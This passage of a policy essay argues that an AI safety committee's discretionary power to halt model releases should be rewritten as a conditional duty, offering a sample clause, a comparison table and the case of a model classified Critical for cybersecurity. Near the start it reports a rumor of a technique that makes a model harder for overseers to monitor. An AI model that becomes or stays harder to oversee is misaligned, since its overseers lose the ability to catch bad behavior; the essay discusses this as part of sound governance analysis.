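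The critics also relay a rumor that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the rumor is true, the model would score higher on tests while its overseers would be less able to catch bad behavior. A committee can consider that tradeoff even though no threshold measures it.

Thresholds can also become outdated, and one in a certificate or a state agreement would be harder to correct than one in a company policy. Even a policy may not be updated promptly. In September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still did not reflect that OpenAI now consisted of two organizations or that the SSC could halt a release.

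A rigid rule can also block beneficial uses. The model that breaks into networks in eight trials out of ten could help a hospital find security flaws in its own systems. A committee could allow its release only to hospitals, banks and power companies, whereas a flat prohibition would keep it from them too.

These are good arguments, but they leave a serious problem. A committee that does not use a discretionary power misses no deadline, breaches no obligation, and does not have to write anything down. The public cannot tell a committee that studied a model for a month and approved it from one that never heard of the model. The summer of 2026 is an example, since it is still not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face attack. A power can lapse this way without anyone deciding to give it up. Members get used to approving releases, new members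 learn from the old ones, and after a few years a refusal would seem extraordinary.

Incentives make this more likely. Fried and Reiter describe such guardians as "agents without principals", who answer to nobody but themselves. They argue that a company cannot reward its guardians for benefiting society because that goal is so open-ended. A committee member who blocks a profitable model will hear complaints at once from executives, and perhaps from employees whose shares are worth less. If she lets it through, she will probably hear none unless there is a disaster. Fried and Reiter worry just as much about guardians who do too much. A stated condition would help with that too, because a committee that halted a model under a clear rule would be much harder to accuse of acting on a whim.

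The argument about unforeseen dangers also has little force for Friday's release, because the company foresaw this danger. It described the capability in its framework, tested for it and found it. Discretion is valuable for dangers that nobody wrote down, but that justifies keeping a discretionary power alongside a duty rather than having no duty.

### The halt power rewritten as a duty

Paragraph 11 of the California memorandum gives the SSC "the authority to require mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release. The same power could become a duty with a condition in a few sentences:

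> If the PBC's Safety Advisory Group, or an outside evaluator chosen by the SSC, finds in writing that a model has reached a Critical capability under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the SSC shall within two business days order the PBC not to release that model, and the PBC shall comply. The order shall last until the SSC finds in writing, with reasons, that adequate safeguards for that capability are working. The SSC shall send each finding to the Attorney General within two business days. Nothing in this paragraph limits the SSC's authority to halt any other release.

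This wording is only an illustration, and a lawyer would add definitions and dispute most of it. But it shows which words the current paragraph lacks.

| Element | Paragraph 11 now | The rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | None | "If [a named body] finds in writing that a model has reached a Critical capability" |
| Obligation | "has and will continue to have the authority" | "shall … order" |
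| Deadline | None | "within two business days" |
| Company's obligation | None | "the PBC shall comply" |
| End of the halt | None | "until the SSC finds in writing, with reasons" |
| Record | None | "shall send each finding to the Attorney General" |

Under this clause, the written finding on Monday would oblige the committee to order a halt by Wednesday. The board's vote on Thursday would make no difference. If the model went on sale on Friday, a judge could establish the breach from the finding, the dates and the company's website. California's attorney general could sue as a party to the agreement, and the court could order the company to withdraw the model until the committee had made its second finding. The clause's last sentence preserves the committee's discretion in all other cases, so it could still stop a model that scored well on every test.

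The company did not sign the agreement in 2025, and it would have to sign for "the PBC shall comply" to bind it directly. It could also avoid the clause by not looking for Critical capabilities, so the agreement would have to require the company to test every major model before release and give the outside evaluator access. A testing duty tied to release would still not cover models that OpenAI uses only for its own research. Because the clause fixes the April 2025 thresholds, the parties would also need a way to update them. They could use the procedure they already have for a change of headquarters, with 21 days' notice to the attorney general before any new threshold took effect.

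The hardest word in the clause is "adequate", because the committee would decide whether the safeguards were adequate. The first sentence removes the committee's discretion, but the committee would regain it when deciding whether to lift the halt. Members who wanted to approve the release could order the halt one day and lift it the next with a page of weak reasons, and a court would be slow to overrule them. But they would have to sign that page and send it to the attorney general, who could ask his own experts whether it was true.

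OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and released it within days. The rewritten clause would have required SSC members to state in writing that the safeguards worked and to explain how they knew. If the safeguards were as good as OpenAI believed, the clause might not have delayed the release.
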